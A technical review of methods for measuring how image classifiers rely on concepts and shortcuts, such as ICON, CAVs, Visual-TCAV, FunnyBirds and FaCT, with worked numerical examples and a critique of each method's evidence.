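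In the skin-lesion experiment, Rane and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to real photos. They pasted an image of a microscope lens into 0–90% of the melanoma photos and trained a VGG-16 on each version. To measure each network's reliance on the artifact, they compared its accuracy on clean test photos with its accuracy on test photos where the artifact was inserted at the same rate as in training. The gap rose from 0.2 percentage points at a rate of 10% to 7.0 at 90%. ICON's score for the artifact at the logits rose from about 0% in the network trained without the artifact to 43%.

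These percentages leave out the unexplained variance and divide the rest among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal split would give each 5.6%.

They then audited the clean network, which was trained without the artifact, on photos in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation. The probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12%. The scores from both classifier-based and difference-of-means CAVs fluctuated but stayed high.

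A second test used a network trained with the microscope artifact and added a timestamp that no network had seen. As the timestamp's correlation with the microscope rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The difference-of-means CAV gave it about 9%, and the classifier-based CAV's figure varied between 0.5% and 11% on neighbouring test sets.

Rane and colleagues treat the correct answer as zero in both tests because the networks couldn't have learned to rely on an artifact that was absent from their training data. But an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output, for instance by covering part of the lesion. Comparing the logits for the same photos with and without the artifact would test its influence more directly.

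### Following a concept through the layers

ICON's scores are shares of each layer's variance, so an analyst can compare them across layers. The microscope artifact accounted for a visible share in the early layers of both the clean network and one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma photos. Its share faded from the fourth layer before the logits onwards in the clean network, but stayed large all the way to the logits in the other. The probe and CAV scores differed only slightly and inconsistently between the two networks.

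A concept can fade even if training didn't teach the network to discard it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, features became harder to decode in later layers even in untrained networks. The comparison between two networks with the same design is therefore more convincing than either network's pattern alone. An auditor usually has only one network, but could at least compare it to a version with random weights.

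The unexplained variance also limits what can be concluded from the pattern. The 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer of the two skin-lesion networks. If the microscope accounts for 10% of the explained variance in one of these layers, it accounts for at most about 2% of the total variance. Even at the logits, the labels left 55% of the variance unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the other.

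### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks that analyse brain scans, where nobody knew which concepts the networks used. One network separated people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported none, with 60.0% accuracy. Sex explained a growing share of the variance from the earliest layer to the logit, where it reached about 40%. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge drinking explained almost nothing more. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked body mass index and a history of addiction highly too.

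A network retrained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking reached only 53.3% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, but the retrained network is a different network, and the test shows only that most of the accuracy depended on the correlation with sex.

The other network estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to age and left 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time right after age.

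To decide between the two methods, Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each, eight in all. For six of these, they could build test groups in which the concept didn't correlate with age. A network that used sex as a clue to age, for example, should do worse on such a group, but the error didn't change significantly for any of the six concepts. They also used a more sensitive test to check whether the network's estimate still depended on each concept after allowing for age and the other seven concepts. They found small dependencies for three concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest.

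The match is slightly less neat than it sounds, because reaction time, one of the three, was also in the probe's top five. Blood pressure, which both methods had listed, also narrowly missed the significance threshold (0.0065 against 0.0063). Neither test supported household income, sex or employment status, which only the probe had ranked highly, and this is the stronger result.

### Variance isn't influence

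At a hidden layer, ICON measures how much of the activations a concept accounts for, which is closer to presence than to influence. If a layer of the toy zebra classifier had one channel each for stripes, hooves and grass, and the three were unrelated, ICON would attribute a third of the activations to each, and grass's share would drop to 0 only at the logit.

Even at the logit, a concept's contribution to the variance depends on how common the concept is. A surgical marker that adds 4 points to the logit but appears in 1% of photos contributes about 0.16 to the variance, while a property that adds 1 point and appears in half of them contributes 0.25. The marker would rank lower despite having four times the effect on the photos that contain it. In the skin-lesion collection, only 184 of about 25,000 photos had a band-aid, so a band-aid shortcut could easily look unimportant.

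Rane and colleagues call their rule for shared variance a convention suited to screening, because it reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a shortcut. Suppose two standardised concepts have a correlation of 0.6 and the logit is $3a + 2.9b$. ICON gives $a$ 81% of the variance and $b$ 19%. If the weights were 2.9 and 3 instead, the scores would swap. An auditor can catch this from the squared weights, which are nearly equal, but not from the importance scores.

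Including the outcome among the concepts can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a skin-cancer logit is $r + 2l$, where $r$ stands for a ruler in the photo and $l$ for real features of the lesion that nobody has labelled. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis, and the two are uncorrelated given the diagnosis. ICON ranks the diagnosis first and attributes 76% of the logit's variance to it and only 5% to the ruler, although the ruler has half as much weight in the logit as the lesion.

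Rane and colleagues say that ICON can miss concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and that the unexplained share doesn't distinguish these from concepts missing from the list, which ICON can't discover. They also say that ICON's results are observational and need follow-up tests, and that they don't yet know when its scores can be read as causal. So a high ICON score is a good reason to run a removal experiment, but a low one is weaker evidence that a concept is harmless.

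### Making concept directions independent

Another approach keeps CAVs but forces them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start with difference-of-means CAVs for all the concepts and adjust them together to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps each CAV close to its concept. In the second term, each row of $C$ is a CAV of length 1, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles to each other. For two CAVs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the similarity is 0.6 and the penalty is $2\times 0.6^2 = 0.72$.

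On celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes, the CAVs became almost perfectly independent and on average still separated pictures with a concept from those without it about as well as before. However, "pale skin" became easier to detect and "young" became harder. When $\alpha$ was too large, the CAVs stayed independent but no longer tracked their concepts.

The benefit was clearest when Erogullari and colleagues removed a shortcut. They put a timestamp on 40% of photos of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the photos with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp CAV from the activations helped only slightly on photos with timestamps and badly reduced accuracy on clean photos. When they removed the independent CAV instead, the network did well on both. The timestamp's heat map also stopped highlighting the box.

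This is good evidence that changing the adjusted direction affects other concepts less, but it doesn't show that the network uses the concept. A network may also encode two concepts, such as a beard and a moustache, in overlapping directions. Making their CAVs orthogonal then makes at least one of them a less accurate description of the network. So disentanglement is most useful before a removal test or a contribution score, while ICON can suggest which concepts to test.

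### What the auditor has to label

Ordinary CAVs can use different example pictures for each concept. ICON and disentanglement both need a single set of pictures labelled for every concept, and ICON also needs the outcome for each picture. In the simulation, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 pictures. One layer before the logit, partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 pictures to match that error.

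But 250 pictures may not be enough for a rare concept. At the rate in the skin-lesion collection, about two would show a band-aid. Correlated concepts raise a similar problem, because only pictures with one concept but not the other can separate them. If two concepts each appear in half of 250 pictures, a correlation of 0.6 leaves 50 such pictures, and 0.94 leaves about 8. If they always appear together, their labels are identical and neither method can tell them apart.

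Delzer and Bender (2026) encountered this problem when comparing ways to correct shortcuts in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They found that labelling pictures by hand is often infeasible, that an automatic tool for finding the groups struggled when some were very small, and that having too few pictures from rare groups made choosing between models unreliable. An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by pasting the artifact into photos that lack it, as Rane and colleagues did with the microscope, but that is much harder for a concept such as age or sex.

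## Checking influence scores against a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how much an ordinary network relies on a concept such as stripes, so researchers have no correct value to compare an influence score with. Deletion tests compare the score with another measurement of the same network, and both can contain the same error if they use the same concept activation vector (CAV). For a stronger check, researchers need a network whose reliance on a concept they can establish without the explanation method.

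### Training networks to use a tag

De Santis and colleagues tried this with the tagged pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras they also used to test their concept maps. They made five versions of the training set, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pictures, and trained a small network on each. The tags varied randomly in size and position.

A network that never saw tags in training can't have learned to use them, but the others could use the tag, the object or both. To find out which mattered more, De Santis and colleagues tested every network on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class. Cucumbers had the T for taxi, taxis had the Z for zebra and zebras had the C for cucumber. A network relies more on the object if it still recognises the cucumbers, and more on the tag if it labels them taxis.

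Accuracy on these pictures is only an approximate ground truth because it shows which of the two influences is larger, but not by how much. Suppose every picture of a cucumber with a T has a cucumber logit of 3 and a taxi logit of 2. Accuracy is then 100%. It would stay at 100% if the taxi logit were 2.9, but fall to 0% if it were 3.1. Accuracy can therefore show whether a method ranks the object and the tag correctly, but not whether an attribution should be 0.4 rather than 0.6.

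As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell for all three classes. It fell fastest for cucumbers. Even when only a small share of the training pictures had tags, the networks mostly mistook cucumbers for taxis. The attributions for "cucumber" and the T tag closely followed this pattern. The attribution for "zebra" rose and fell with accuracy on zebras, while the attribution for the C tag moved the opposite way. Accuracy on taxis stayed high in every network except the one whose training pictures were all tagged, and the "taxi" attribution was consistent with that.

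TCAV scores matched the ground truth only for the network trained without tags, where they were high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags. For the other networks, scores were high for both objects and tags, even as accuracy fell. TCAV doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect, so the taxi and its tag can both score close to 1 even when the network relies mainly on the tag.

This is better evidence for De Santis and colleagues' attributions than their deletion test, because the accuracy figures don't depend on a CAV. However, they scored the concepts only at the last convolutional layer, where it is usually easiest to estimate influence correctly. They also judged the agreement from trends in a chart, and the tags are much simpler than most concepts an auditor would care about.

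### A class recognised by what is missing

The fully tagged network labels any picture without a C or a T a zebra, so it mislabels a taxi with a Z tag because the T is missing. The attributions for the Z and the taxi are both almost zero, which is correct, and the accuracy rule is wrong to rank the Z above the taxi. Swapping the tags both removes the T and adds the Z, and testing the same taxis without any tag would have separated the two effects.

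The attributions still can't show that the classifier labeled the image a zebra because the tag was missing, since a missing tag has no region for the concept map to mark.

A small example shows how hard this is to fix. Let $c$ and $t$ be 1 when the picture has a C or a T and 0 otherwise, and let the cucumber logit be $4c$ and the taxi logit $4t$. The zebra logit could be $2 - 4c - 4t$, so that either tag lowers it. It could also be a constant 2, which wins whenever the other two logits are 0. Both networks make the same predictions. If the three classes are equally common, the average training picture has $c = t = 1/3$. For a picture with neither tag, the missing C gets these scores from integrated gradients (IG):

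| | Tags lower the zebra logit | Zebra logit is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in the zebra logit, zero baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Credit in the zebra logit, average baseline | 1.33 | 0 |
| Credit in zebra's lead over cucumber, average baseline | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Prediction after someone adds a C | Cucumber | Cucumber |

With a baseline of zeros, a missing tag always gets an influence score of zero. An average baseline shows the influence of the missing C in one network but not in the other, where the tag acts only through the cucumber logit. Seeing its influence there requires explaining the difference between two logits, as Visser and colleagues do. Adding a C to the picture shows the rule in both networks without any baseline, but the analyst first has to think of adding it.

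De Santis and colleagues also applied two saliency methods, IG on pixels and Grad-CAM, to the fully tagged network. Grad-CAM extends the class activation map to more kinds of network by using gradients to weight the channels. For "taxi" and "cucumber", both methods highlighted the right tag. For "zebra", both highlighted the whole picture instead of the Z, which De Santis and colleagues interpret as a search for the missing tags. This interpretation fits what the network does, but someone who didn't already know the rule could just as easily conclude that the network relied on the background.

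If every concept scores near zero in a picture that the network labels confidently, a concept absent from the picture may be influencing the label, or the analyst may have left an important concept off the list.

### Asking GPT-5 to read the explanations

An explanation can also contain the right answer and still mislead its reader. To compare how clearly the methods communicate, De Santis and colleagues gave explanations to GPT-5, a language model that can also process pictures. They explained 30 pictures of cucumbers and 30 of taxis for two networks, the one trained without tags and the fully tagged one. For each explanation, GPT-5 had to say whether the object or the tag was more responsible for the decision. It could also answer that it couldn't tell, which counted as wrong.

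| Method | Cucumbers | Taxis | Overall | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| IG on pixels | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0% |

The setup of this comparison strongly favours Visual-TCAV. All the prompts named the two candidate concepts, but only Visual-TCAV gave GPT-5 a separate heat map and numerical score for each one, along with example pictures. GPT-5 could answer by picking the concept with the higher score. With the other methods, it got one map without concept names and had to work out whether the bright areas belonged to the object or the tag. Some of the errors counted against Grad-CAM were cases where GPT-5 abstained. When it did choose an answer from Grad-CAM's map, it was right about 84% of the time.

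The 98.3% suggests that Visual-TCAV's scores rank the two concepts correctly in almost every individual picture, which the averages alone wouldn't show. But comparing the two scores directly would have confirmed this without a language model. The test also left out the zebras, where the scores can't represent the real reason, and the networks trained on partly tagged pictures, where the right answer is less clear.

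A fairer test of the saliency methods would add up the credit they give to the tag and compare it with the credit they give to the object, so no reader would have to interpret the map.

### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that Hesse and others introduced in 2023, makes this kind of calculation possible. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the program can redraw the same bird without its beak instead of covering part of the picture with a grey patch. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx, their method that combines concept maps with relevance scores, on 500 FunnyBirds pictures from 50 classes.

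The benchmark first adds up an explanation's credit within each part. It then measures three properties of the explanation.

- Correctness measures whether the parts with more credit are also the ones whose removal lowers the class's logit more. It rescales the average rank correlation, $\bar\rho$, to run from 0 to 1: $\text{correctness} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bar\rho$.
- Completeness combines several checks. For example, keeping only the parts that the explanation marks as important should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The explanation should also leave out parts that don't matter.
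- Contrastivity uses a bird that shares two parts with one class and two other parts with another class. Each class's own parts should get more credit when the method explains that class.

One of the completeness checks also accounts for redundancy. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a class, an explanation that marks only the beak gets the full score on this check. Correctness does not account for redundancy, because removing just one of the parts could leave the logit unchanged.

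| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

ConEx comes first on all three, but its correctness score of 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28, since a score of 0.5 means no relationship. For example, if the true order of a bird's parts is wings, eyes, beak, tail and feet, an explanation that ranks them beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail would score 0.65, slightly more than ConEx's average. The contrastivity score is more impressive, since a random map would score about 0.5.

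ConEx is the only concept method in the table, so the results don't show how it compares with other concept methods. Elisha and colleagues used the five bird parts as ConEx's concepts, so the benchmark didn't test its automatic search for concepts. ConEx may also have had an advantage on correctness, because its removal step is close to what the correctness score measures.

FunnyBirds can show that a network relies on the beak, but not whether it relies on the beak's shape or colour. Removing the beak removes both, and the benchmark's sum over the beak's pixels does not distinguish them either.

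### Networks whose contributions add up exactly

Another way to get a known answer is to design a network whose concept contributions follow directly from its calculations. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder.

An ordinary layer adds a constant that doesn't belong to any input, which makes it difficult to divide the output among the inputs. A B-cos layer has no constant. Each of its units computes

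$$(\hat{w}\cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w},x)|^{B-1}$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $\hat{w}$ is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, and $B$ is a fixed setting. The cosine measures how well the inputs match the weights, so a poor match reduces the output. For any particular picture, the cosine term is just a number that can be multiplied into the weights. The layer then acts as a simple weighted sum, and so does a whole stack of B-cos layers, though the weights change from picture to picture.

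The sparse autoencoder supplies the concepts. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations at each position as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 patterns, usually with at most 32 active at each position. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so the logit of class $c$ is exactly

$$z_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c(x,y)\,u_k(x,y)$$

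where $u_k(x,y)$ is the amount of pattern $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c(x,y)$ is its weight for this picture. The inner sum is the concept's contribution. Zhou and colleagues' class activation map divides up the logit in a similar way, but only at the last layer. Here the sum works at any layer where the network has a sparse autoencoder.

In one photo of a school bus, a "yellow" pattern in an early layer contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. In another example, the network mistook basketball for volleyball. Patterns for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, which plausibly explains the confusion. Because all the classes share one dictionary, an analyst can compare a pattern's contributions across classes.

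With methods such as CRAFT, rebuilding the activations from concepts can make an explanation differ from what the network computes. In FaCT, the rebuilt activations are part of the network, so any information the autoencoder loses affects the network's accuracy instead. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. That figure excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. The autoencoder adds little computation. Processing 50,000 pictures took 108 to 112 seconds with it and 104 without. The bigger limitation for an auditor is that FaCT explains only networks built this way.

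Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's contributions with gradients and Sobol indices by deleting patterns in the order of importance each method gave. On 400 ImageNet pictures, the logit and the accuracy fell fastest with FaCT's contributions, especially in earlier layers. But the Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because the large number of patterns limited sampling to 4 rounds per picture, compared with the 32 used for CRAFT. Even those 4 rounds took more than 32,000 runs of the network.

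Part of the steep fall in early layers came from a few patterns that were active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent the average activations, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. When they protected these patterns from deletion, the sharp initial drop disappeared, though FaCT's contributions still did best. A pattern that is always active can act like the constant in the zebra example. It could get exact credit for a zebra label that depends on the absence of two tags.

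### What exact addition leaves open

More than one set of contributions can add up exactly to a unit's output. For example, a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and inputs of $(4, 3)$ has a weighted sum of 4.8 and a cosine of 0.96, so its output is about 4.6. One way to divide this output between the inputs is to multiply the weights by the cosine, which gives each input a contribution of about 2.3.

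| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| IG from a baseline of zeros | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in output after setting the input to zero | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

IG's credits also add up to the output, but they give more weight to the second input, as removal does. The B-cos contributions correctly describe how the unit computed 4.6 for these inputs, but not what happens when an input changes, because the cosine changes too. So FaCT's contributions still need testing against removals, and IG would have been a useful addition to the deletion test because its credits have the same exact total.

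Exact contributions also don't show what a pattern means. In a study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's patterns much easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network, but they gave some patterns low ratings. Highlighting where a pattern was active often helped, especially for simple patterns in early layers, such as curves. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not be interpretable. They had described one pattern as limbs, but when they used an automatic tool to name the patterns, the best of its top three names for that one was "flexible".

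The dictionary can also vary. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different limits on the number of active patterns produced dictionaries with similarity scores of 0.70 or 0.76, depending on the layer, where 1 means identical. A second FaCT network could therefore divide the same logit among somewhat different concepts and still give exact contributions.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

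Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes, but they test this in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines why these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper covers explanations that score input features or select the important ones, but the same problem arises with concepts.

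Two examples are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much the class score falls when the model gets only the selected features, so a good explanation has a low value. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the model gets everything except those features, so a good explanation has a high value.

Suppose a dalmatian classifier responds to spots, $a$, floppy ears, $b$, and a collar, $d$:

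$$z = 4\cdot\min(1,\,a+b) + 3d$$

In a photo with all three, the logit is 7. One explanation selects the spots and another selects the collar.

| Explanation | Logit with only this concept | Sufficiency | Logit without this concept | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Collar | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The two measurements rank the spots and the collar differently, and both are correct. The spots score higher on sufficiency because they produce more of the logit on their own. The collar scores higher on comprehensiveness because it has no substitute, whereas the ears can replace the spots.

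Their third example, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a numerical score. It uses the scores to predict how the output will change when the input changes, then averages the squared errors over many changes. The result depends on which changes the tester includes. In the toy zebra photo, the gradient for stripes is 0 and IG's credit is 3. If the tester lowers the stripes from 1 to 0.9, the logit doesn't change. The gradient predicts this exactly, while IG's credit predicts a fall of 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09. If the tester removes the stripes completely, the logit falls by 3. IG's credit predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts no change, for a squared error of 9.

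Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging the model's response to each comparison, and the way it combines the judgments. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so two tests can give different results without either being wrong. The tester has to justify the choices by the explanation's purpose. As a case study, they use the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. They found that this setting justifies some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons but leaves others unresolved.

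This account convincingly explains the dalmatian example, where the two tests measure different things. But a test can still measure its own target badly, for instance because a grey patch distorts the network's output, and Shanklin and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem.

An auditor can often choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency by considering which error is the concern. If the concern is that the classifier will miss dalmatians without collars, comprehensiveness is the relevant test because it measures how much the logit falls when the collar is removed. If the concern is that a collar could make the classifier label any dog a dalmatian, sufficiency is the relevant test because it measures how high the logit gets with the collar alone.
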